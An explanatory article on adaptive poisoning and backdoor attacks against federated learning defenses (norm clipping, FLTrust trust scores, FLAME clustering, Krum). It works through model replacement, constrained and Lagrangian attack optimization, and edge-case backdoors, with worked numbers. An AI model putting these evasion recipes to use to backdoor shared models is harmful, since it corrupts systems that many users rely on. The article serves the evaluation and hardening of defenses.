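# Adaptive attacks against trust-scoring, clustering and norm-bounding defenses in federated learning

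## Background: federated training, poisoned updates and the three kinds of check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate participants, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server holds the shared model. Each client improves a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with typed messages and photographs in mind. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list later uses, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalization of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank.

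The server cannot see what data a client trained on or whether it trained honestly. An attacker who controls a client can therefore send any numbers as its update, a practice researchers call poisoning. The server has to judge clients almost entirely by their updates, and an attacker who knows what the server looks for can design updates to pass its checks.

### One round of training

In each round the server picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current shared model. Each picked client trains that model further on its own data, typically by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The client then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with. The difference is its model update, a vector with one entry for every parameter of the model. The server averages the updates, adds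 the average to the shared model and starts the next round:

w_new = w + α · (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_K g_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here w is the shared model, g₁ to g_K are the updates from the K picked clients, n₁ to n_K are the numbers of training examples those clients hold, and α is the server's learning rate, often 1. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100, so a client can gain influence by overstating its number. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) weights all clients equally for that reason, and the worked examples below do the same.

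Most software provides plain averaging, which offers no protection because a single malicious client can move the average anywhere by sending large enough numbers. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fourteen federated learning platforms from industry and academia and found a poisoning-resistant averaging rule in only three.

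### Updates as vectors

A real update is too big to inspect by eye. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) attacks an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters, so each update to it has 2.7 million entries. Many defenses reduce these entries to a length and a direction.

The length, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries: ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …), where the subscripts now number the entries of one update. To compare the directions of two updates a and b, a server can compute their cosine similarity:

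cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and a typical honest update is (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Another client sends (4, 3), which also has length 5. The cosine similarity of the two is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. A third client sends (6, 8), which is twice as long as (3, 4). Its cosine similarity with (3, 4) is exactly 1, because multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its direction, so a server that checks only direction will miss it. A fourth client sends (−3, −4), which cancels one honest client's update. Its cosine similarity with (3, 4) is −1, but its length is the usual 5, so a server that checks only length will miss it.

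Nguyen and colleagues sort backdoored updates into three groups by direction and length. Some point well away from the honest updates, for instance because the attacker trained for many passes or on a lot of poisoned data. Others point in roughly the same direction as the honest updates but are much too long. The rest are close to honest updates in both direction and length because the attacker constrained the training or scaled the result down. These are the hardest to filter out.

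### What attackers want, and how to measure it

An untargeted attack tries to make the shared model wrong on ordinary inputs in general. The natural measure is the test error rate, the share of clean test inputs the model gets wrong. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) raised the test error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier from 0.11 to 0.77. The server used Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbors.

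A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on inputs that carry a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or a feature that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, taught an image classifier to label green cars as birds. The backdoor success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Testers report it alongside the test error rate, which a backdoor attacker tries not to change. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that untargeted attacks are easier to detect because they damage the performance that people monitor.

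Backdoor success rates can be misleading. If the test set has ten equally common classes and the tester adds triggers to every input, a clean model will score about 10% by labeling the target class correctly. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts any rate below 10% as a failed attack. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) excludes inputs that truly belong to the target class, which lowers the baseline. The rate also varies from round to round, so a peak or an average alone can give a poor picture of an attack. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' runs, an ordinary backdoor attack peaked at 47% but averaged 8%.

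Acceptance rates measure the defense's decisions rather than the finished model. They are the shares of malicious and benign updates that the defense accepts, counted separately. In one test by Zhuang and colleagues, FLAME, a defense that groups updates by direction, accepted 0.17% of the malicious updates from an ordinary backdoor attack and 73% of the benign ones. That is a good result, though FLAME also rejected more than a quarter of the benign updates. An accepted malicious update may do no harm, so acceptance rates supplement the other two measures but cannot replace them.

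### Model replacement

Averaging weakens a lone attacker's update. Suppose that 100 clients take part with equal weights, the server's learning rate is 1, and one client sends a backdoored update of length 2. The server divides that update by 100, so the update moves the shared model by 0.02. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the shared model quickly loses a backdoor introduced this way.

The attacker responds by multiplying the update by 100 before sending it. The server receives an update of length 200, divides it by 100, and moves the model by the full 2.

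Let G be the current shared model, X the backdoored model the attacker wants to replace it with, and m the number of clients in the average. The attacker sends m(X − G), which averaging reduces to X − G. The honest clients' updates are also averaged in, but late in training they largely cancel out, so the new shared model is close to X. If the server's learning rate is not 1, the attacker divides m by it. An attacker who knows neither m nor the learning rate can raise the scaling factor a little each round and check how well the backdoor works in the model the server returns.

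In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the scaling factor was 100. One malicious client, selected in a single round, immediately raised the image classifier's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without reducing its accuracy on the main task. The backdoor's effect then faded gradually. Training on poisoned data alone achieved nothing in one round. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, 8 malicious clients were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while poisoned data alone would have needed 400.

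Those results are from 2018 and concern plain averaging. A server that checks the lengths of updates can easily detect one of length 200 among updates of length 2.

### Three kinds of check

The most direct response is to limit the length of updates with a norm bound. The server either rejects longer updates or clips them (scales them down to the bound). With a bound of 2, the attacker in the example again moves the model by 0.02.

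A trust score depends on the direction of a client's update. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset, called the root dataset, to produce a reference update. It then weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the reference update, treating negative values as zero.

Clustering and spectral filters compare the clients' updates with one another rather than with a reference. A clustering defense such as FLAME discards updates that fall outside the main group, while a spectral defense finds the directions in which the updates vary most and discards updates that lie far out along them.

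Many defenses combine several of these ideas. FLAME, for example, also clips updates and adds random noise. Most experiments still include older rules for comparison. Besides Krum, these include the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter.

Trust scores and filters of this kind require access to individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the combined update to the server because individual updates can leak private data. Limits on length are a partial exception. Sun and colleagues note that clients could in principle prove that their updates respect a bound without revealing the updates, although doing this efficiently was still a research problem in 2019. However, Chen and colleagues report that more than half of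 the industrial platforms they examined do not use secure aggregation, so the conflict does not arise there.

### Why honest updates look unusual

Checks on direction work best when honest updates resemble each other, but honest updates often differ. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are effectively random draws from the same pool. McMahan and colleagues expected non-IID data from the start, because one person's phone reflects that person's habits and doesn't represent the population.

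A client whose photographs are nearly all of dogs will honestly train the model to recognize dogs and make it somewhat worse at recognizing everything else. Its update will point away from the average, so to a filter it may look much like an attacker. The server cannot just tighten the filter, because learning from unusual data is a large part of the purpose of federated learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server must therefore accept even local models that are inaccurate and far from the shared one, which lets an attacker submit models that differ widely from it too. Zhuang and colleagues' acceptance rates partly support this. When they moved from IID to non-IID data, the share of malicious updates that got past FLAME in an ordinary backdoor attack rose from 0% to 17% on one large image model and from 0.2% to 6% on another, but barely changed on a small model.

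Experimenters usually have to create non-IID data from a standard dataset, and many do it with a single parameter, q. Fang and colleagues used the same scheme but called the parameter p. Cao and colleagues describe it for 100 clients and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They randomly split the clients into ten groups of ten, one group per digit. Each image of a 5 goes to the group for 5 with probability q, and to each of the other nine groups with probability (1 − q)/9. A random client in the chosen group receives the image.

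With q = 0.1, each image is equally likely to go to any group, so the data is IID. With q = 0.5, the most common setting, an image has a chance of about 0.056 of going to each group other than its digit's own, and roughly half of a client's images show its own group's digit. Zhuang and colleagues treat q = 0.8 as highly non-IID. At q = 1, each client would have images of only one digit.

Other experiments, including Zhang and colleagues', draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter α (unrelated to the learning rate above) works the other way round, so a smaller α means more uneven data. Readers can easily misread a table if they forget which of the two parameters it uses.

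### What the attacker knows

A malicious client knows at least its own data, its own training code and the shared model it receives each round. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack that uses only this information and needs no communication between malicious clients. Most published attacks assume that malicious clients can share what they know. They can then average the updates they get from honest training to estimate what the benign clients are sending.

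The attacker may also know the defense. A provider might publish its averaging rule to win users' trust, and security researchers prefer not to rely on secrecy. Nguyen and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the server's operations, and Sun and colleagues assume it knows the exact norm bound.

The strongest assumption is that the attacker sees every other client's update before sending its own. Fang and colleagues concede that this has limited applicability in practice, and use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. How much the extra knowledge helps the attacker depends on the rule under attack. For a simple digit classifier, their attack on Krum gave a test error rate of 0.72 when the attacker knew only its own clients' data and updates, and 0.80 when it knew everyone's. Against the trimmed mean, the error rate rose from 0.23 to 0.52 with the extra knowledge. Chen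 and colleagues object that an attacker who waits for everyone else's updates will probably miss the deadline for sending its own.

An attack's strength depends on how many clients the attacker controls as well as on what the attacker knows. The malicious share is the fraction of clients under the attacker's control. Fang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both set it at 20% by default, with every client taking part in every round. Real servers sample a subset of clients each round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random and the attacker controls 20, at least one malicious client will be picked in about nine rounds out of ten. The attacker would need to control roughly 70 clients to be nearly certain of having four or more picked in a round.

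An attacker designs or tunes an adaptive attack to get past the particular defense in use. A defense-agnostic attack, such as the one in *XFED*, does not require knowing which defense is in use. Adaptive attacks are the harder test, and they determine a defense's margin, which is how much of its no-attack performance a defended model keeps under the strongest attack tested on it. For backdoors, the backdoor success rate must also stay low.

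Krum shows how much the choice of attack and baseline can matter. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Cao and colleagues measured a test error rate of 0.54 for Krum with no attacker present. Label flipping, in which malicious clients train on wrong labels, raised it only to 0.56, but the attack that Fang and colleagues had built for Krum raised it to 0.90, the same as random guessing. Plain averaging with no attacker had an error rate of 0.16. Cao and colleagues use that figure as their baseline, rather than Krum's own 0.54, so that any accuracy lost to the defense itself counts against it.

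## Turning a defense's check into a constraint on the attacker

An attacker who knows how the server checks updates does not have to guess which ones will pass. The check divides all possible updates into those the server accepts and those it rejects, and the attacker wants the most harmful one on the accepted side. This is a constrained optimization problem:

maximize (harm to the shared model after aggregation), subject to (every malicious update passes the check)

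The harm term refers to the model after aggregation because even a very harmful update does little if the server gives it almost no weight. For most defenses, nobody can solve this problem exactly, since an update has millions of entries and the attacker cannot try every candidate. Published attacks therefore simplify the problem, and a poor simplification makes the defense under test look better than it is.

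Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, often reduce the search to a single number. They take a poisoned update p, which the server would reject, and a typical honest update b, and consider only the updates on the line between them:

g = p + γ(b − p)

The attacker sends the poisoned update unchanged when γ = 0 and the honest update when γ = 1. It wants the smallest γ that passes the defense's check, because a smaller γ keeps more of the poison.

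### What the constraint looks like

The simplest constraint is a norm bound τ, which requires the attacker's update g to satisfy ‖g‖ ≤ τ but leaves its direction free. Yang and colleagues attack a clipping defense of this kind by starting from an honest update and shifting every entry by the same amount in the direction opposite its sign, as far as the bound allows. With the honest update (3, 4) from the earlier example and a bound of 5, subtracting 7 from both entries gives (−4, −3). This also has length 5, so the server does not clip it, even though its cosine similarity with the honest update is −0.96.

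A cosine threshold limits direction instead. The attacker's update g must satisfy cos(g, r) ≥ t, where r is the server's reference update and t is the threshold, so the allowed updates form a cone around r. An update of length L that only just passes has a component of length tL along r and a component of length √(1 − t²)·L perpendicular to it. With L = 5 and t = 0.8, these lengths are 4 and 3. Even with t = 0.95, the perpendicular component is about 1.6, and in a model with millions of parameters the attacker can choose from millions of perpendicular directions.

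The threshold constrains an untargeted attacker much more than a backdoor attacker. An untargeted attacker has to contribute some progress along r, which is the opposite of what it wants, while a backdoor attacker wants the model to keep working on ordinary inputs anyway. FLTrust's cutoff is zero, but an update just above that gets a low trust score, so the attacker loses influence.

A cluster boundary is harder to write as a constraint because it depends on the other clients' updates. FLAME computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of updates, then uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, to keep the group containing more than half of the clients. The edge of that group has no formula, so Yang and colleagues substitute a condition that an attacker can calculate. The malicious update's largest cosine distance from any honest update must not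 exceed the largest cosine distance between two honest updates. They rotate the poisoned update toward the honest average until it meets this condition, then restore its original length.

The substitute condition is reasonable, but it differs from FLAME's rule. HDBSCAN clusters updates by density, so it may still discard an update that satisfies the condition but has few close neighbors. A single unusual honest client also loosens the constraint on the attacker by increasing the largest distance between honest updates.

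Yang and colleagues attack MDAM, a filter that uses straight-line distance, in much the same way. To tolerate up to f malicious clients out of n, the server keeps the n − f submissions that lie closest together. The attacker makes all f of its submissions identical and moves them toward the honest average until the server selects them in place of f honest ones.

### Putting the server's own rule into the problem

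Fang and colleagues avoid the need for a substitute by inserting the aggregation rule itself. Let g be the combined update the server would compute if every client were honest, and g′ the one it computes under attack. Let s be a list of signs, with +1 for each parameter that would have increased without the attack and −1 for each that would have decreased. In each round the attacker solves

maximize sᵀ(g − g′), where g = A(g₁, …, g_n) and g′ = A(g₁′, …, g_c′, g_{c+1}, …, g_n)

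A is the server's rule, and the first c of the n clients are malicious. The expression sᵀ(g − g′) adds up how far the attack moves each parameter against its unattacked direction. Suppose g = (0.3, −0.2) and the attack changes it to g′ = (0.1, 0.1). The signs of g are (+1, −1), so the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

A already contains the check, so the attacker needs no separate condition for passing it. A malicious update that the server would discard gains the attacker nothing. Fang and colleagues also tried maximizing the distance between g and g′ in any direction, which worked about as well against Krum but much worse against the trimmed mean and the median.

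The trimmed mean has a proven best attack when the attacker sees all the honest updates. If a parameter would have decreased without the attack, every malicious client sends a value above the largest honest one. If it would have increased, they send values below the smallest. The server trims these extreme values, but it also trims equally many honest values from the other end. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the server averages only the 60 highest or 60 lowest of the 80 honest values, which shifts the result in the direction the attacker wants.

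The attack on Krum has no such neat solution, so Fang and colleagues made two approximations. First, every entry of the crafted update has the same size, λ, and is opposite to the direction that parameter would move without the attack. Second, the other malicious clients send near-copies of the crafted update, because Krum favors updates with close neighbors. The attacker starts from a calculated upper limit on λ, runs Krum, and halves λ until Krum selects the crafted update.

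Fang and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations may be suboptimal. Halving alone can leave λ at little more than half the largest value that works, if that value is just below one that failed. In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr judged the solution far from optimal even for Krum. Their own attacks use whichever malicious direction works best for the dataset, such as the opposite of the honest average, and search for the largest multiple of it that gets past the defense. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, where the attacker couldn't see the honest updates, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by 11.8% and theirs by 45.6%. The defense was the same for both attacks, so the earlier test had missed most of the damage. The gap is probably smaller on the non-IID data that Fang and colleagues created, where Shejwalkar and Houmansadr agree that the older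 attack is effective.

The following test error rates show what happens when the attacker inserts the wrong rule into the framework. They come from Fang and colleagues' experiments with a simple digit classifier, in which the attacker knew only its own clients' data and updates.

| Rule the attack was built for | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|---|
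| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Someone who tested Krum only with the attack built for the trimmed mean would conclude that it was perfectly robust.

### Penalties, projections and multipliers

Fang and colleagues' attacks construct an update directly, but a backdoor attacker usually has to train one, and so has to build the constraint into the training. A toy problem shows how the three common ways of doing this differ. Suppose an update has only one entry, x. The attacker's training loss is (x − 10)², so the backdoor works best at x = 10. Honest clients send values near 0, and the server rejects anything above 4. The attacker's best choice is therefore x = 4.

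Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, in a method they call constrain-and-scale:

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class measures errors on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server. The weight α is between 0 and 1 and is not the learning rate. The attacker trains on batches that mix clean and backdoored examples, stops once the model has learned the backdoor well enough, and scales up the result before sending it. For a server that compares each submitted model with the current shared model, Bagdasaryan and colleagues set L_ano to one minus the cosine similarity between them. This attack achieved higher backdoor accuracy than training without the penalty and then scaling, and its model stayed close to the shared one in direction.

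The difficulty is choosing α. In the toy problem, with x² as the penalty, the attacker minimizes α(x − 10)² + (1 − α)x², which gives x = 10α. With α = 0.7 the attacker sends 7, and the server rejects it. With α = 0.1 the attacker sends 1, which passes but does little. The strongest attack that passes is x = 4, which requires α = 0.4. A tester who tried only 0.1 and 0.7 might report that the defense had forced the attacker to choose between stealth and effect, when the tester had actually chosen poor values of α.

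Penalties are harder to balance when a defense uses several checks at once. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, give an example in which the main loss is 10 and two penalties are 1 and 0.0001. Reducing the second penalty barely lowers the total loss, so training does little to reduce it, even if the corresponding check is the one that gets the update rejected. Changing α does not help because it scales both penalties together.

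Projection needs no such weight. The attacker trains freely for a while, moves the result to the nearest allowed point, and repeats. In the toy problem, any value above 4 becomes 4. For a length limit, projection means scaling the update down. Sun and colleagues train backdoors under a norm bound this way, and *Attack of the Tails* (2020) does the same to prepare a model before model replacement. Projection works well when the nearest allowed point is easy to calculate. It usually isn't for a cluster boundary, and Yang and colleagues use projection only for the length constraint in their attack on FLAME.

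The third way is to let the weights tune themselves. Krauß, König and colleagues, in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a paper from the 2024 NDSS security conference, do this with a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian. They write each constraint as h(x) ≤ 0 and give it its own multiplier μ, which acts as a price for breaking that constraint. The attacker minimizes

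L = f(x) + (1/2ρ) · Σ [max(0, μ_j + ρh_j(x))² − μ_j²]

and after each step updates every multiplier:

μ_j ← max(0, μ_j + ρh_j(x))

Here f is the attacker's ordinary training loss, and ρ is a fixed constant that sets how fast each multiplier μ rises. In the toy problem, h(x) = x − 4. With ρ = 2 and μ = 0, the first minimum is x = 7. That breaks the constraint by 3, so μ rises to 6, and the next minima are 5.5, 4.75 and 4.375. The excess halves each time, so x converges to 4 without the attacker having to find the right α.

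An attacker could also keep increasing an ordinary penalty, but when the penalty is very large, tiny changes in the model cause huge changes in the loss, and training becomes unstable. The multipliers help enforce the constraint, so ρ can stay moderate.

### What the automatic method achieved

In AutoAdapt, a method by Krauß and colleagues, the attacker first trains honest models on the clients it controls and computes the quantities the defense checks, such as cosine and Euclidean distance from the shared model. The smallest and largest honest values of each quantity become two constraints on the poisoned model. The attacker trains that model without the constraints at first, then adds them for the last part of training. Because the two constraints can conflict, AutoAdapt resets a constraint's multiplier to zero as soon as that constraint holds. It also saves the best model found so far,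 in case later training violates a constraint again.

The standard experiment had 20 clients, 9 of them malicious, training an image classifier on IID CIFAR-10 data. The attacker wanted the model to label green cars as birds. Bringing the whole model's cosine distance into the honest range took four to seven batches of training, and bringing both cosine and Euclidean distance into range took five to fifteen. The hardest test imposed 28 constraints, requiring both distances to fall in the honest range in each of seven layers. After two to four passes over the data, AutoAdapt satisfied 26 of them and narrowly missed the other two.

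For comparison, the researchers ran Bagdasaryan and colleagues' penalty with nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty worked in the simpler cases, although the resulting models stood out more in other measurements. In the layer-by-layer tests, it always left at least one layer outside the honest range, so a defense that examined every layer would have caught that attack but missed AutoAdapt's.

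Krauß and colleagues then attacked four defenses:

- A simple filter that ran HDBSCAN on cosine distances had separated the unadapted malicious models from the honest ones. After adaptation it removed one honest model and no malicious ones, and the shared model's backdoor success rate was 100%.
- FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, examines only the last layer. Adapting that layer was enough to get past it.
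- Krum and Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected models, chose only poisoned models. The backdoor success rate was again 100%.

This is a narrow set of defenses. Krum had already failed against much simpler attacks, and the clustering filter lacks FLAME's clipping and noise. The paper explains how AutoAdapt might be used against FLAME, FLTrust and DeepSight (a filter that also inspects the last layer), but reports no experiments on them. The malicious share of 45% is close to the most any majority-based defense could tolerate, and more than twice the 20% that Fang and colleagues used.

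The paper's reported speed-up of 15 times compares AutoAdapt with running all nine values of α. One client's training took 10.9 seconds without adaptation, 14.6 seconds with AutoAdapt active for one pass over the data, 25.5 seconds with a single value of α, and 229 seconds for all nine α runs. AutoAdapt was only about 1.7 times as fast as a single run, but the factor of 15 is the relevant one for a tester who doesn't know the right α in advance.

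A failed AutoAdapt attack does not prove that a defense is safe. The mathematical conditions behind the multipliers guarantee the best solution only for convex problems (roughly, those with a single valley), and training a neural network is not a convex problem. The method also needs a loss function for each check, which Krauß and colleagues admit can be very hard to construct, so an attack may fail because its loss function is poor even if the defense is weak.

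### What counts as an adaptive adversary

Papers on defenses often say they considered an adaptive attacker, but Krauß and colleagues found no common definition of one. Some evaluations they reviewed used weak optimization methods or gave no details of the method, and others left out adaptive attackers. Claims that two defenses withstand adaptive attacks can therefore rest on tests of very different difficulty.

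Krauß and Dmitrienko had already described two adaptive adversaries in 2023. The classical one writes a loss function for the defense in use and balances it against the attack's loss with α, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. The strong one first scales all the losses to the same size, so that large ones don't dominate training. It may also freeze some parameters or copy them from an honestly trained model. They report that the strong adversary got past nine existing defenses but not their own, MESAS, which applies six measurements in sequence. That is encouraging for MESAS, but the adversary still used a single α and scaled the losses only once.

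The 2024 paper, co-written by both MESAS authors, proposes AutoAdapt as the new baseline. Under it, an adaptive adversary knows the server's code and its defenses, controls fewer than half of the clients, learns the accepted ranges from honest training, and uses self-tuning multipliers to stay within all of them at once. The paper's experiments cover four defenses but not MESAS, so they do not show whether its earlier success would hold under this stronger test.

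Defining the adversary by its method lets different research groups run the same test. But methods go out of date, and a defense can pass just because that particular optimizer has trouble attacking it. The alternative is to define the adversary by its goal, as whoever finds the most harmful update that the defense accepts. This is the right standard, but no experiment can confirm that its attack found that update. In practice, AutoAdapt makes sense as a minimum test. A defense that fails against it is weak, while one that passes needs further tests designed around its own rule.

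### Questions to ask of an adaptive test

Four questions help to judge whether a test was hard enough.

The attacker's optimization problem should include every part of the defense. Fang and colleagues tested a server that discarded the updates that most increased the loss on 100 validation examples, then applied the trimmed mean. Under attack, the test error rate stayed at 0.12, the same as without an attack, while it rose to 0.23 with the trimmed mean alone. But the attacker had optimized against the trimmed mean only, so the result shows that the extra filter stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. When a test uses a substitute for the real rule, as with Yang and colleagues' condition for FLAME, the final updates should still go through the real defense.

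To show whether the optimization converged, a good report gives the acceptance rate for malicious updates and the amount by which each constraint was still violated at the end. If the server rejected nearly all the malicious updates, the attacker may have given evasion too little weight. If it accepted them all but they did no damage, the attacker may have given evasion too much weight. The tester should vary α or tune it automatically, try several starting points, and check whether a longer search does more damage.

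How well a defense performs in a test depends on the attacker's goal and the type of attack. An attacker can easily maximize distance from the honest updates, but that distance is only a proxy for harm. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier untargeted attack failed completely against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction from its past behavior. Their backdoor attacks succeeded against all three, so a test with only the untargeted attack would have missed these weaknesses.

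A defense should be tested over several rounds. Most attacks solve a new problem in each round and ignore what they did in the last one. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, observe that the effects of such attacks can cancel out across rounds, so a defense may look stronger than it is because the attack is inconsistent. Defenses that use past rounds can also be hard to include in an attack's optimization. Yang and colleagues could not easily do this for FLDetector, and attacked it without using its rule. The server's choice of final model also affects the result. When Fang and colleagues let the server keep the best model from any round, instead of the last one, the error rate of a median-based digit classifier under attack fell from 0.28 to 0.11. A test should use the same stopping rule as the real system and let the attacker plan for it.

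## Testing a limit on update length

A norm bound is the easiest check for an attacker to pass, because any update can be scaled down to fit. Acceptance rates are therefore a poor measure of how well the bound works. A server that clips oversized updates still accepts all of them, and an attacker who knows the bound will stay within it. A test has to measure how much damage an attacker can do with updates that are within the bound.

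### The one-round budget

A server that clips replaces each update g with

clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/τ)

where τ is the norm bound. If g is shorter than τ, the denominator is 1 and nothing changes. If g is longer, the division shrinks it to length τ and keeps its direction. The server then averages the clipped updates as usual. Sun and colleagues print the rule as a sum, without dividing by the number of clients, but the numbers in their experiments include the division.

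If c of the n clients are malicious and all send the same update, they can move the shared model by at most α·c·τ/n in one round, where α is the server's learning rate and τ is the bound on update length. With 100 clients and α and τ both set to 1, a replacement update of length 200 from one attacker moves the model by 2 without clipping and by 0.01 with clipping. Ten attackers together can move the clipped model by 0.1.

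The shift of 0.1 from ten attackers who agree on a direction can match the combined contribution of the 90 honest clients. If the honest clients sent updates of length 1 in unrelated directions, their combined contribution would have a length of only √90/100, or about 0.095. This is an extreme case, because real honest updates share some direction, especially early in training. But they cancel out more as the model approaches convergence.

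The budget calculation also assumes that the server weights all clients equally. If the server instead weights clients by the number of examples they report, a client that overstates its count tenfold gets nearly ten times the budget, regardless of the norm bound.

An attacker who knows the bound can keep its updates within it, so rejecting long updates limits the attacker no more than clipping them does. But rejection discards an honest client's long update entirely, while clipping shortens it and keeps its direction.

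### Backdoors within a known bound

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. Each of 3,383 writers became a client with about 100 images, so differences in handwriting made the data non-IID without an artificial split. The server picked 30 clients per round.

The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Because handwriting varies, the researchers counted each targeted writer as a separate backdoor task. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labeled examples of the targeted 7s, so their training could undo the backdoor.

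In the constrained attack, the attacker trains a backdoored model that differs from the shared one by no more than τ/β, then multiplies the difference by β before sending it. The factor β cancels out the averaging and is about 30 in this experiment. With a bound of τ = 3, the attacker trains a change of length 0.1 and sends an update of length 3. The server accepts it, divides it by 30, and moves the model by the 0.1 that the attacker trained. Limiting the change during training, before multiplying it, lets the attacker optimize a model close to the one the server will end up with.

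The strength of the backdoor depended heavily on the share of malicious clients. Sun and colleagues compared a share of 3.3%, which put an attacker in every round, with a share of 0.33%, which put one in one round out of ten. The backdoor weakened as the share fell below 1%, both with no limit on update length and with a limit of 10.

The backdoor also became harder to insert under a bound of 10 as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50. With more writers targeted, a model of fixed size has more trouble learning the exceptions while staying accurate on everything else, and honest clients hold more examples that correct them.

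The researchers then tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10 with an attacker in every round. In most rounds, 90% of updates from honest clients were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 was well above that length but still stopped the backdoor, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise after clipping at 5 weakened the backdoor more than clipping alone, with little loss of accuracy.

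So the outcome changed somewhere between 0.1 and 0.17 of movement per round. Those figures are specific to this model, backdoor and training procedure. Sun and colleagues offered no method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise, and they warned that their attack might not be the strongest possible. An attacker could search directly for the most damaging update of the allowed length, or plan across several rounds.

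### Projected training and rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* improved the attack mainly by choosing a better backdoor. The attacker trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned data using projected gradient descent. Whenever its model v ends up farther than δ from the shared model w, the attacker moves v back to w + δ(v − w)/‖v − w‖ and continues training. The radius δ is normally the largest distance from w that the server allows.

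Projecting repeatedly lets the attacker keep adjusting the update's direction at the length it will send. Scaling the finished update down once would also satisfy the bound, but the best direction for a long update may not be the best for a short one. A variant also boosts the update, as in model replacement, while keeping the result within δ.

The backdoors target edge cases, inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely or never appear in honest clients' data. Formally, every input in the attacker's set has probability at most p under the data distribution, for some small p above zero. One backdoor makes a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes. Another makes a classifier label 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. A third makes a model classify positive tweets about the film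 director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

An attacker can target such inputs with a shorter update for two reasons. The first is that honest clients do not correct the mistake. If nobody else has pictures of Southwest planes, no honest update pushes the model back toward "airplane", and a small change can survive from one round to the next. Consistent with this, the attack weakened on all five tasks when honest clients held some of the edge cases with correct labels, although it stayed fairly strong when they held half.

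The second reason is that the weight change can be smaller when backdoor inputs lie farther from ordinary data inside the network. To plant a backdoor in one layer, the attacker needs a weight change Δ that shifts the layer's output for backdoor inputs but not for ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary input reaches the layer as (1, 0), a backdoor input reaches it as (1, 0.1), and the attacker needs to shift the output by 1. The first entry of Δ must be 0 to leave the output for the ordinary input unchanged, and the second must be 10. If the backdoor input reaches the layer as (1, 2) instead, a second entry of 0.5 is enough.

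*Attack of the Tails* includes a theorem along these lines:

‖Δ‖ ≤ ε · √|D_edge| / ρ

Here |D_edge| is the number of backdoor examples, and ε is the size of the input perturbation that would make the unmodified model give the attacker's labels. The smallest singular value of the layer's activations, ρ, is small when the activations for some examples are nearly the same as those for others, or nearly linear combinations of them. The bound therefore gets looser as the backdoor covers more examples or as those examples become harder to tell apart from ordinary data.

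The theorem shows that a suitable change exists, but not that training will find it. It also requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples in the combined data, which few practical models have. The toy calculation is more useful for understanding why edge cases need only a small change to the model than the theorem is for estimating the size of that change.

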